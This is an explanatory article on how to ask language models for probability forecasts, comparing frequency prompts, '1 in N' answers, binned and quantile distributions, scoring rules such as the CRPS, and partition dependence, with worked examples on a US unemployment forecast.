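Frequencies aren't always easier for people to understand either, at least when they are reading a forecast rather than making one. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. It also describes experiments from 2008 in which suiting the presentation to the decision people had to make mattered much more than choosing between probabilities and frequencies.

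### Frequency prompts in a forecasting test

The main forecasting evidence comes from *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, a June 2025 paper by Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They tested 38 prompts on 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, using four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the training data of all four models ended.

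One of the 38 prompts was a control that asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. The frequency prompt added the question "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" before asking for a percentage. It therefore tested a count as a step toward a direct number, not as the final answer.

The table shows this prompt and four others that either concern base rates or made forecasts worse. Changes in Brier score are relative to the control, and negative numbers are improvements. The last column shows how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

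| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Give a probability | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency-based reasoning | First say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Multiple reference classes | Estimate the probability for several groups of similar events, then combine them | −0.004 | 13.9 |
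| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it after each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Of the 37 alternatives to the control, the frequency prompt had the largest estimated improvement, 0.014, but it was not statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.774 after correcting for the number of prompts they tested. A real improvement of that size would be useful, since the four models' average scores ranged only from 0.208 to 0.227.

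The p-value of 0.774 for the frequency prompt appears to be too high, because the correction for multiple comparisons seems to have been applied twice. The paper's test statistic, −2.563, corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.010. Correcting this once for 37 comparisons gives 0.128, which the paper lists as uncorrected, and correcting it again gives 0.774. The result is still not significant at 0.128, but it is much closer to significance than 0.774 suggests.

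A simpler analysis in the same paper did find the frequency prompt significantly better than the control, with an improvement of 0.019 and a corrected p-value of 0.022. "Base rate first" also passed this test. However, this analysis treats each forecast as independent evidence, even though the four models answered the same 100 questions. A question that happened to suit the frequency prompt could therefore count in its favor up to four times.

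Luck can also explain much of the improvement. The standard error of each estimate was about 0.005, so if none of the 37 prompts helped, the best-scoring one would typically look about 0.01 better than the control by chance. Both the frequency prompt and "base rate first" lowered the average forecast, from 45.3% to about 42.7%. If most of the 100 events did not happen, lower forecasts could improve a prompt's score without helping the models tell likely events from unlikely ones.

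The evidence of harm is stronger. In the main analysis, only the "Bayesian reasoning" and "propose-evaluate-select" prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The "base rate first" prompt did no significant harm, although it also begins with a past frequency. Unlike that prompt, the Bayesian one asked for a new probability after each piece of information, and its forecasts were further from 50% than those of any other prompt. The models may have overreacted at each step or counted overlapping evidence more than once. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing it properly.

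In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions, using the original four models and two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of the prompts combined the most promising ones from the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt tools, and some came from earlier papers on forecasting. None was significantly better than the control. The frequency question improved the Brier score by 0.008 when combined with step-by-step reasoning and by 0.004 when combined with "base rate first".

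The only significant effect was again harmful. A prompt that superforecasters had written for ForecastBench made the score worse by 0.023. It asks the model to give odds for the event, think of related statements, give new odds assuming each is true, and settle on final odds, but the final answer has to be a percentage.

The cause could be any of these steps, but switching between odds and percentages is a likely source of mistakes. A probability of 35% corresponds to odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54, and a model that wrote 0.54 as "54%" would be 19 points too high. This mistake always raises the forecast, which is consistent with the prompt's average forecast of 50%, compared with 41.5% to 44.8% for the models whose averages the paper gives across all prompts. Someone who asks for odds should convert them in a program, with p = odds/(1 + odds), rather than leave this to the model.

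Newer models have replaced all six and may respond differently to these prompts. The two studies give no strong reason to add the frequency question, though adding it takes little effort and is probably harmless. They do give a reason to avoid elaborate instructions on how to update, at least without testing them first.

### Counts in problems with an exact answer

Forecasting questions have no known correct probability, so it is hard to see whether a prompt made the reasoning better or just shifted the numbers. Problems with an exact answer, like those in Jhang's experiments with response scales, avoid this difficulty. The same study included a base-rate experiment, called Experiment C, with 24 newly written scenarios, four for a trial run and 20 for the main run. The correct answers after a positive test are:

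| Base rate | Detects 90%, false alarms 10% | Detects 80%, false alarms 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.33% | 13.91% |
| 10% | 50.00% | 64.00% |
| 30% | 79.41% | 87.27% |

Every scenario appeared once with probabilities and once with counts out of 10,000. In the first cell, for example, 100 of 10,000 people have the condition, and 90 of them test positive. Another 990 of the 9,900 people without the condition also test positive, so the probability of having the condition after a positive test is 90/1,080, or 8.33%. As Jhang notes, counts also reduce the number of calculation steps, so an advantage for counts in this experiment could not have settled the dispute about why they help.

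Jhang scored the answers by their average distance from the exact answer and also measured whether they responded enough to the base rate. The second measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because Bayes' rule becomes addition on that scale. For the first test, the log-odds after a positive result equal the log-odds of the base rate plus ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. A change in the log-odds of the base rate should therefore change the log-odds of the answer by the same amount, a slope of 1. A model that ignored the base rate completely would have a slope of 0.

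Jhang planned to test whether the slope was below 1 when models answered with probabilities and whether counts raised it. But in the trial run, the six configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small open model Qwen3-8B, were already almost perfect when they gave a direct number. Jhang therefore dropped the tests and reported the main run only descriptively. The slopes there were again close to 1 and the errors small, so counts could improve almost nothing.

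However, these problems were unusually clear because they gave the numbers in a table. When Jhang later put problems of this kind into prose, two small models did much worse. GPT-4o mini was off by 10.9 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 29.9, although each average covers only four problems. For a small model, stating the evidence clearly may matter more than giving the figures as counts.

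Araya studied how models reason, not how accurate they are. The early-2025 reasoning models in that study did not use counts unless told to, and then used them inconsistently. Araya considers this a missed teaching opportunity, because counts would make the reasoning easier for students to follow. Counts would also make forecasts easier to check. A user can check both numbers in "14 of the 40 months with rising claims" more easily than a bare "35%".

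### Odds and the public's estimates of extinction

Asking for frequencies can change answers far more when the event is rare. One example is a survey about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces a report on this survey of 912 college graduates from the general public, and on a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on various risks made forecasts from June to October 2022. The graduates first gave percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

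The table shows the median estimates for 2100.

| Group and format | Human extinction | Extinction caused by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1 in X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a researcher at the institute, said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Many respondents may have used "2%" to mean "very unlikely".

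The new estimates are not necessarily better. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples that people saw, so the survey can't show how much each change affected the estimates. The examples clearly had some effect. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the researchers removed the lowest ones in further work, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as the list allowed. Percentages have a similar problem, since a scale from 0 to 100 makes 1% look like the smallest answer above zero.

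The answer format may also matter by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a count such as 1 in 20. Someone who wants to express a small risk might therefore pick a lower probability when answering with a count. This could explain the direction of the change, but hardly its size.

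The institute had not repeated the follow-up with superforecasters or experts by the time of the interview. These groups may be less sensitive to the format because they have more practice with probabilities or firmer views on the subject.

### When to ask for "1 in N"

A count out of 100 is too coarse for rare events, because 0.2% rounds to 0 out of 100. The user can ask about more cases (0.2% is 20 out of 10,000) or ask for an answer in the form "1 in N". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that counts may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, which need decimals when written as percentages.

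Above 1%, "1 in N" has little to offer. With whole numbers, it can't express anything between 33.3% and 50%, so the 35% forecast for the unemployment question would become 1 in 3. It is best kept as a second question. If the model's direct number is below about 1%, the user can ask again in a new conversation:

> Estimate the probability that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is 5.0% or higher in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release, due on 8 January 2027. The rate was 4.0% in November. (Add past data here.)
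>
> Think through the evidence first. Then end with one line in exactly this form, where N can be any number from 1 upward: Probability: 1 in N

A first answer of 0.5% and a second of 1 in 250 (0.4%) agree well enough. If the second is 1 in 50,000 (0.002%), the answers probably depend heavily on the format, and neither is very reliable. The user then needs better evidence, such as how often the rate has risen by a full point in one month.

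Even a long record gives only a rough answer for events that have hardly ever happened. If something has not happened in 900 months, Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary month in which it happened and one in which it did not, giving a probability of 1 in 902 for the next month. A model that answers 1 in 10 million needs some reason beyond the record, such as that the event would require several unlikely things at once.

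Forecasts in the form "1 in N" must be converted to probabilities before averaging. For example, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 are 10% and 0.1%, which average to 5.05%, or about 1 in 20. Averaging the Ns would wrongly give 1 in 505. These forecasts are also easy to compare incorrectly, because a larger N means a smaller chance. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing counts with different denominators. The chances of being struck by lightning and of becoming president are easier to compare as 333 and 10 in 100 million than as about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million.

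The main danger is that the model copies its N from the prompt. Jhang's experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a nearby number, gives some idea of the risk. Models estimated factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or too low, which the prompt described as the output of a random-number generator. On an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved by the same factor as the number, direct answers scored about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. The index was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

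Stronger models may thus resist an irrelevant N, but GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the facts, whereas nobody can know a forecast's outcome in advance. The safest prompt contains no examples. If a user wants to include some, it is worth asking twice, with a different lowest example each time. If the answer follows the lowest example, it is no more informative than the ones Karger's respondents gave.

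Examples can also provide evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she said that stings were probably slightly more common, which implies a chance at least three times as high as her first guess. Lightning was useful because she could compare the two causes of death. A newborn's chance of becoming president would have been little help.

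Karger suggests testing formats for rare events on questions like these, where statistics give a good answer, and then using the best format where no statistics exist. In early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though he cautioned that this might not hold up. Testing language models this way requires less familiar statistics, because the figure for lightning deaths may be in a model's training data, and the model would then be reproducing it instead of estimating it.

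## Asking for a distribution: bins, quantiles and named curves

A distribution over unemployment rates gives the probability of a rate above 4.0%, shows how likely a rate of 4.5% is, and provides a rate to use in a budget. A single forecast of 35% for a rate above 4.0% gives only the first. Asking for all the ranges in one query also prevents some contradictions between forecasts.

There are four common ways to get a distribution from a language model. The answers in this table all fit roughly the same forecast. Some questions refer to the unrounded rate, which was 4.03% in November.

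| Way of asking | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bins | Divide 100% among these values for the December rate: 3.8% or lower, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.2% or higher. | 8%, 20%, 37%, 23%, 12% |
| Quantiles | Which values does the December rate, before rounding, have a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below? | 3.78%, 3.94%, 4.01%, 4.09%, 4.27% |
| Named curve | Describe the December rate, before rounding, with a normal distribution. Give the mean and the standard deviation. | Mean 4.01%, standard deviation 0.11 points |
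| Samples | Give one figure that the December rate could turn out to be. (Asked 100 times.) | 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.0%, 3.9%, ... |

A named curve is compact, because two numbers fix the whole distribution. The normal curve in the table puts 7%, 22%, 35%, 26% and 10% in the five bins, which gives a 36% chance of a rate above 4.0%. But the shape of the curve also determines how likely extreme values are. This normal curve gives a rate of 5.0% or more a chance of less than one in a quadrillion, although the published rate rose by about ten percentage points in a single month in April 2020. A forecaster who says "about 4.0%, give or take 0.1" probably doesn't think a rate of 5.0% is that unlikely.

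Sampling needs no special answer format, since the user just counts how often each value comes up, but the count is noisy. If a model has a 35% chance of answering "above 4.0%", the share in 100 answers will typically fall between 30% and 40%. The answers may also vary less than they should given the model's uncertainty about the rate. A model that gives its best single estimate could answer "4.0%" nearly every time, much as the models in the Prophet Arena experiment voted too heavily for one side.

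### Scoring a distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to distributions. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity is x or less, and let y be the actual value. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Published unemployment rates move in steps of 0.1 points, so the integral becomes a sum. Suppose the Bureau publishes a rate of 4.1%, and treat the two outer bins as exactly 3.8% and 4.2% to keep the example short.

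| Is the rate at or below | Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8%? | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 3.9%? | 0.28 | 0 | 0.0784 |
| 4.0%? | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| 4.1%? | 0.88 | 1 | 0.0144 |

The squared differences add up to 0.5217. Multiplying by the step of 0.1 gives a CRPS of 0.052 percentage points.

Each row is the Brier score of a yes/no forecast, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. Honest reporting gives the best expected score on each threshold and therefore on the sum. The CRPS also accounts for distance from the outcome. If the rate turns out to be 4.1%, it penalizes probability placed on 4.2% less than probability placed on 3.8%.

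If a forecast puts 100% on one value, its CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. Someone certain of 4.0% would score 0.1 here. If the rate were 4.0%, that person would score 0 and the binned forecast would score 0.022. But if the five probabilities are right, the expected score is 0.061 for the binned forecast and 0.083 for the certain one.

The pinball loss scores quantile forecasts. If a forecaster gives the value q for the quantile τ, such as 0.95, the loss is τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. With a 95% quantile of 4.27%, a rate of 4.37% gives a loss of 0.095, while a rate of 4.17% gives a loss of 0.005. Because of this 19-to-1 ratio, a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting a value that the rate has a 5% chance of exceeding. Averaging the pinball loss over all τ between 0 and 1 and doubling it gives the CRPS. The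 easiest way to compare forecasts in different formats is to convert them all to distributions and compute the CRPS for each.

### Converting bins into quantiles and back

A published rate of 4.0% means a rate between 3.95% and 4.05% before rounding. The edges between the five bins are therefore 3.85%, 3.95%, 4.05% and 4.15%, and the probabilities of a rate below each edge are 8%, 28%, 65% and 88%. The median is the rate at which this cumulative probability reaches 50%. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the median is (50 − 28)/37 = 0.59 of the way from 3.95% to 4.05%, which is 4.01%. The same method gives a 25% quantile of 3.94% and a 75% quantile of 4.09%.

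The 5% and 95% quantiles fall in the outer bins, which have no outer edge. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, follow earlier studies in assuming that an open bin is twice as wide as the bin next to it. The lower bin then runs from 3.65% to 3.85% and the upper one from 4.15% to 4.35%, which gives the quantiles of 3.78% and 4.27% in the first table. If the upper bin ran to 4.55% instead, the 95% quantile would be 4.38%. The outer quantiles of a binned forecast can therefore depend as much on the assumed bin width as on the forecaster's probabilities.

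Converting back also loses information. The rate of 3.85% is 0.07 points above the 5% quantile, and the 25% quantile is 0.16 points above it. With a straight line between the two, the probability of a rate below 3.85% is 5% + 20% × 0.07/0.16 = 13.75%. The full result is:

| Bin | Original | After conversion to five quantiles and back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8% or lower | 8% | 14% |
| 3.9% | 20% | 15% |
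| 4.0% | 37% | 34% |
| 4.1% | 23% | 19% |
| 4.2% or higher | 12% | 18% |

The probability of a rate above 4.0% rises from 35% to 37.5%, which hardly matters. The tails change more. The straight lines spread the probability between the 5% and 25% quantiles evenly, while the original forecast put most of it near the 25% quantile. Two more quantiles, at 10% and 90%, would bring the tails down to about 9% and 15%. If a decision depends on a threshold, it is better to make that threshold a bin edge from the start.

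### Answers that break the rules

The probabilities in a binned forecast should add up to 100%, but a model's answer may not. If the model gives 10%, 25%, 45%, 30% and 15%, the total is 125%, and dividing each number by 1.25 gives a usable 8%, 20%, 36%, 24% and 12%. Rescaling can hide a worse mistake, though. A model might accidentally give running totals of 8%, 28%, 65%, 88% and 100%, which add up to 289%. Rescaling these would turn the 35% chance of a rate above 4.0% into 65%. A program should rescale only when the total is close to 100%, such as between 95% and 105%, and otherwise ask again.

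Long lists of options also make zero probabilities hard to interpret. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probability that a given traveler would choose each of 300 airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. They had to rescale the probabilities and repair or discard malformed answers. For a traveler leaving Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave a non-zero probability to 19 airports in one answer and to 32 across 20 answers. The most likely destinations soon stopped changing, while the unlikely ones kept varying. The study tested invented preferences rather than forecasts, but its results suggest that a zero in a long list may only mean the model left the option out. It seems sensible to use few bins and not to treat a zero as proof that a value is impossible.

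Quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found that some people gave their five values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve. Sorting repairs a reversed list. It would also make a bell-shaped list look valid, but whoever wrote it probably misunderstood the question, so asking again is safer. Equal adjacent quantiles are not a mistake if the question is about the published rate, which has only one decimal.

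The outer bins can hide the part of the distribution that matters. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for unemployment in the fourth quarter was 4.3%. Five bins built around that figure would have been "4.1% or lower", 4.2%, 4.3%, 4.4% and "4.5% or higher". The forecaster in the running example would now put 88% in the first bin, which would not show whether the rate is likely to be above 4.0%. When an outer bin gets a large share, the user should add bins on that side and ask again.

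Typical mistakes with named curves involve units. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) lets models describe quantities with a normal, lognormal or beta distribution. The lognormal curve suits quantities that are always positive and sometimes very large, such as company funding, but its parameters are on a logarithmic scale. For a median of $30, a model has to enter ln 30, or about 3.4, and the prompt warns that entering 30 would mean a median of about $10 trillion. The prompt also tells models to express their uncertainty about the average of a group, not the variation between its members. A model forecasting unemployment could make a similar mistake by giving the spread of the rate over past decades instead of its uncertainty about December.

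Here is a quantile prompt that guards against most of these mistakes:

> Forecast the US unemployment rate for December 2026, seasonally adjusted, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release, due on 8 January 2027. Use the rate before rounding: unemployed people as a percentage of the labor force.
>
> Today is 5 December 2026. The rate before rounding was 4.03% in November. (Add past data here.)
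>
> Think through the evidence first. Then give the values that the rate has a 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% chance of falling below. The values must increase from left to right. They should show how uncertain you are about this one figure, not how much the rate has varied over the years.
>
> End with one line in exactly this form, with two decimals: Quantiles: N%, N%, N%, N%, N%, N%, N%

### How the choice of bins moves the answer

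An answer can follow all the rules and still depend on the bins, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) gives the example of two questions about where the S&P 500 stock index will finish the year. One offers "below 7,000" and "above 7,000". The other keeps "above 7,000" but splits the lower range into "below 6,500" and "between 6,500 and 7,000". Experiments of this kind consistently find that people give "above 7,000" a higher probability in the first version, although the event is the same.

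Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain it as a drift toward equal shares. In their account, people start by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little toward what they believe. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the result as a weighted average. If b is the probability someone really believes, n the number of bins and d the strength of the drift, then

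reported probability = (1 − d) × b + d/n.

Suppose a forecaster believes a tail has a 10% chance, and the drift toward equal probabilities is 0.2. As one of four bins, the tail gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%. Splitting the tail into two bins of 5% each, for five bins in all, gives each half 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, so the whole tail gets 16%.

Suppose the forecaster believes in every case that the unemployment rate has a 35% chance of being above 4.0%. The same drift would affect this forecast.

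| Bins offered | Bins above 4.0% | Reported chance of a rate above 4.0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8% or lower, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1% or higher | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| 3.8% or lower, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.2% or higher | 2 of 5 | 36% |
| 3.8% or lower, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.2%, 4.3% or higher | 3 of 6 | 38% |
| 4.0% or lower, 4.1%, 4.2%, 4.3%, 4.4% or higher | 4 of 5 | 44% |

Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Suleymanov lists studies that found it in professional forecasters, options traders, doctors and auto mechanics.

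The weighted average may not be the right formula. In Suleymanov's model, people raise each probability to a power λ and then rescale the results to total 100%. With λ = 0.8 and the other 90% divided equally among three bins, the 10% tail becomes 12.2% as one bin and 13.7% as two. Splitting the tail still raises its probability, but by less than under the weighted average. The two formulas differ most for events the forecaster considers impossible. The weighted average gives such an event 4% when it is one of five bins and the drift is 0.2, whereas the power formula leaves it at zero.

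Suleymanov also fitted the model to data from an experiment on coin flips. With a single value of λ, the model fitted people's answers better overall than the assumption that they reported their beliefs exactly, but for some sets of bins that assumption fitted better. The strength of the effect therefore probably depends on the bins, and a correction worked out for one set may not suit another.

These studies tested people, but a similar test works on a language model if you ask the question twice, in separate conversations, with different bins. Suppose the model gives a 33% chance of a rate above 4.0% when that range is one of four bins, and 38% when it is three of six. Equal shares would be 25% and 50%, so under the weighted average the drift is (38 − 33)/(50 − 25) = 0.2, and the underlying belief is (33 − 0.2 × 25)/0.8 = 35%. Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction based on their model and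 reported preliminary evidence that it works for people. With a language model, it is safer to treat the calculation as a warning sign than to correct every answer with it, because a five-point difference can also come from random variation between replies.

The width of the bins also matters. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs every quarter, asks economists to divide 100% among ranges for economic variables. In the third quarter of 2026, it had 32 forecasters and used ten ranges for the yearly average unemployment rate. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey Form Examples* show that the survey's unemployment ranges changed in 2014, 2020 and 2024.

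Changes like these affect how uncertain the forecasters appear. In 2014, the survey narrowed its bins for one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator, from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Forecasters would have needed about eight bins instead of four to express the same distribution. According to research that Knüppel and Pavlova cite, they used five on average, so the range they covered shrank from about 4 points to 2.5. Measured uncertainty fell sharply, while uncertainty about the survey's two other measures of inflation, whose bins did not change, stayed fairly stable. Knüppel and Pavlova conclude that the narrower bins were the most likely cause of the drop.

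Professional forecasters seem to adjust their distributions to the bins a survey offers, rather than copying in a fixed one. If models do the same, a narrow forecast may reflect narrow bins rather than confidence, and it would be a mistake to compare the spreads of forecasts made with different bins.

Earlier answers may also influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes both this effect and the drift toward equal shares in the weighted average for people who fill in online surveys or workbooks. A user who wants independent distributions from a model should start a new conversation for each one.

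### Bins and quantiles compared in people

Bins reduce overprecision in people, the tendency to be too sure of one's estimate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, it often contains it much less than 90% of the time. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge instead divided the whole range of possible answers into bins, asked people for a probability for each, and calculated the intervals from these probabilities. Overprecision was significantly lower in three experiments, and the result held for different overall ranges and bin sizes.

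Haran and colleagues attribute this to people having to consider outcomes they would otherwise overlook. The drift toward equal shares may also contribute, because it moves probability from the most likely bins to the others, which widens the distribution. If so, one bias would partly cancel another, which helps only if people are too confident to begin with.

Zhu and colleagues, including researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested the two formats on 1,147 people to see which measured a person's forecasting skill more reliably. The participants answered six questions in each format, such as what the dollar would be worth in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. In one format, they divided 100% among five bins, and in the other they gave the values for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

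| Measure of reliability | Bins | Quantiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys that accuracy in the three between them explained | 17% | 66% |
| Internal consistency of the six questions in a form (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the highest) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

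Quantiles were much more reliable on all three measures, and simulations suggested why. When the outcome was close to what most forecasters expected, the scores for bins were bunched together and hardly separated good forecasters from bad ones. When the outcome was surprising, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on unlikely bins could get a perfect score.

The study does not show that quantile forecasts are more accurate, because it scored the two formats with different measures, and a format can rank forecasters well without improving their forecasts. Its preprint also reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common with quantiles. Someone who wants to rank several models on a small number of questions has a good reason to try quantiles, though the result for people may not carry over to models. For a single forecast, the study gives little reason to prefer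 either format.

### What models do with distributions

The most useful evidence on distributions from language models is a benchmark that Renda and colleagues published in October 2025. They calculated its 178 statistics from Glassdoor job postings, PitchBook company finances and NHANES, a US health survey. A typical one is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures rarely appear in print, so a model can't simply recall them. For each statistic, the models chose a curve and gave its parameters.

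Renda and colleagues compared each curve with a simple statistical estimate from five random rows of the same data. The table shows each model's CRPS divided by that of the estimate, so a ratio below 1 means the model scored better than the estimate.

| Data | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glassdoor | 3.31 | 4.56 | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.42 |
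| NHANES | 1.86 | 2.76 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| PitchBook | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Only one of the 15 ratios is below 1. Every model did worst on Glassdoor, perhaps as much because of the data as because of the models. Company funding varies enormously, so five companies give a poor estimate of the average, while five salaries probably give a better one. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

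The curves were still useful when combined with data. When the researchers started from o4-mini's curve and updated it with the five rows, the estimate was closer to the truth than one from the rows alone in about 70% of cases in all three areas. For unemployment, the equivalent would be to combine the model's curve with a simple statistical forecast based on past changes in the rate.

The models' stated uncertainty was less useful. They tended to overestimate, so more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the curves. On PitchBook, even the best models' intervals had to extend three standard deviations either side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, whereas 1.3 would be enough for a well-calibrated normal curve. Wider curves reliably went with larger errors only in the health data.

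Renda and colleagues also compared formats on GPT-4o and o4-mini. They asked for the curve's parameters directly, for five quantiles and the type of curve, or for a mean and a standard deviation. The choice of format made no notable difference to accuracy or calibration. This suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of the quantities, which a different format can't supply. But Renda and colleagues did not test bins, and Zhu and colleagues compared bins with quantiles only in people, so neither study shows which of the two works better for a language model.

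Some benchmarks avoid asking for a distribution at all. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, take a model's single estimate and a confidence score C between 0 and 1, which they compute from token probabilities. They then build a normal curve around the estimate with the standard deviation

σ = σ_max × (1 − C) + σ_min × C.

The benchmark's designers choose σ_max and σ_min, so they partly determine the width of the curve. With C = 0.7 and σ_min = 0.05 points, a σ_max of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.185 points for the unemployment rate, and a σ_max of 0.3 gives 0.125, though the model's answer is the same in both cases. Setting the width this way may be reasonable for ranking small models that can't give a sensible distribution, but a user who needs the spread should ask the model for it.

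Sampling is the remaining option, and it can take a lot of compute if the user needs many answers to each question. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a way to avoid it with open models. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers and had it predict the next number 100 times for each sequence. They then trained small networks called probes to predict the quantiles of these 100 answers from the model's internal state before it had written anything.

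The probes' 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53% of the model's answers, depending on the size of the numbers, and their 90% intervals contained about 91%. Information about the spread is therefore largely present in the model before it writes the first digit. A separate probe, trained to predict the mean of the answers, predicted the next number about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

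The intervals were much less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained the probes on artificial sequences and tested them on real ones, the 90% intervals contained only 68% of the model's answers. Probes trained on some real datasets and tested on others reached 82%. Each model also needs its own probes, and training them requires the samples they are meant to replace.

These percentages measure how well a probe reproduces the model's own answers, not how often the interval contains the true value. If the model is overconfident, an accurate probe will be too. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. For their models, the user has to ask for a distribution in the prompt or collect samples.

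## Asking for words such as "likely"

A model that puts the chance of a December rate above 4.0% at 35% could answer "unlikely". Converting the estimate to a word loses detail, because the same word may stand for 25% or 40%. Anyone who wants to score the forecast or bet on it must then convert the word back to a number, which may differ from the model's estimate.

### How people read probability words

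In March 1951, US intelligence agencies jointly warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent of the CIA, recounts that a State Department official then asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

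Kent wanted estimates to use a fixed table of phrases and their odds. He first attached odds to 11 phrases, then cut the list to five because he decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions: almost certain (93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 points. He left "possible" out of the table and reserved it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues objected that the table gave language a false precision, and he dropped the idea of printing it in every estimate.

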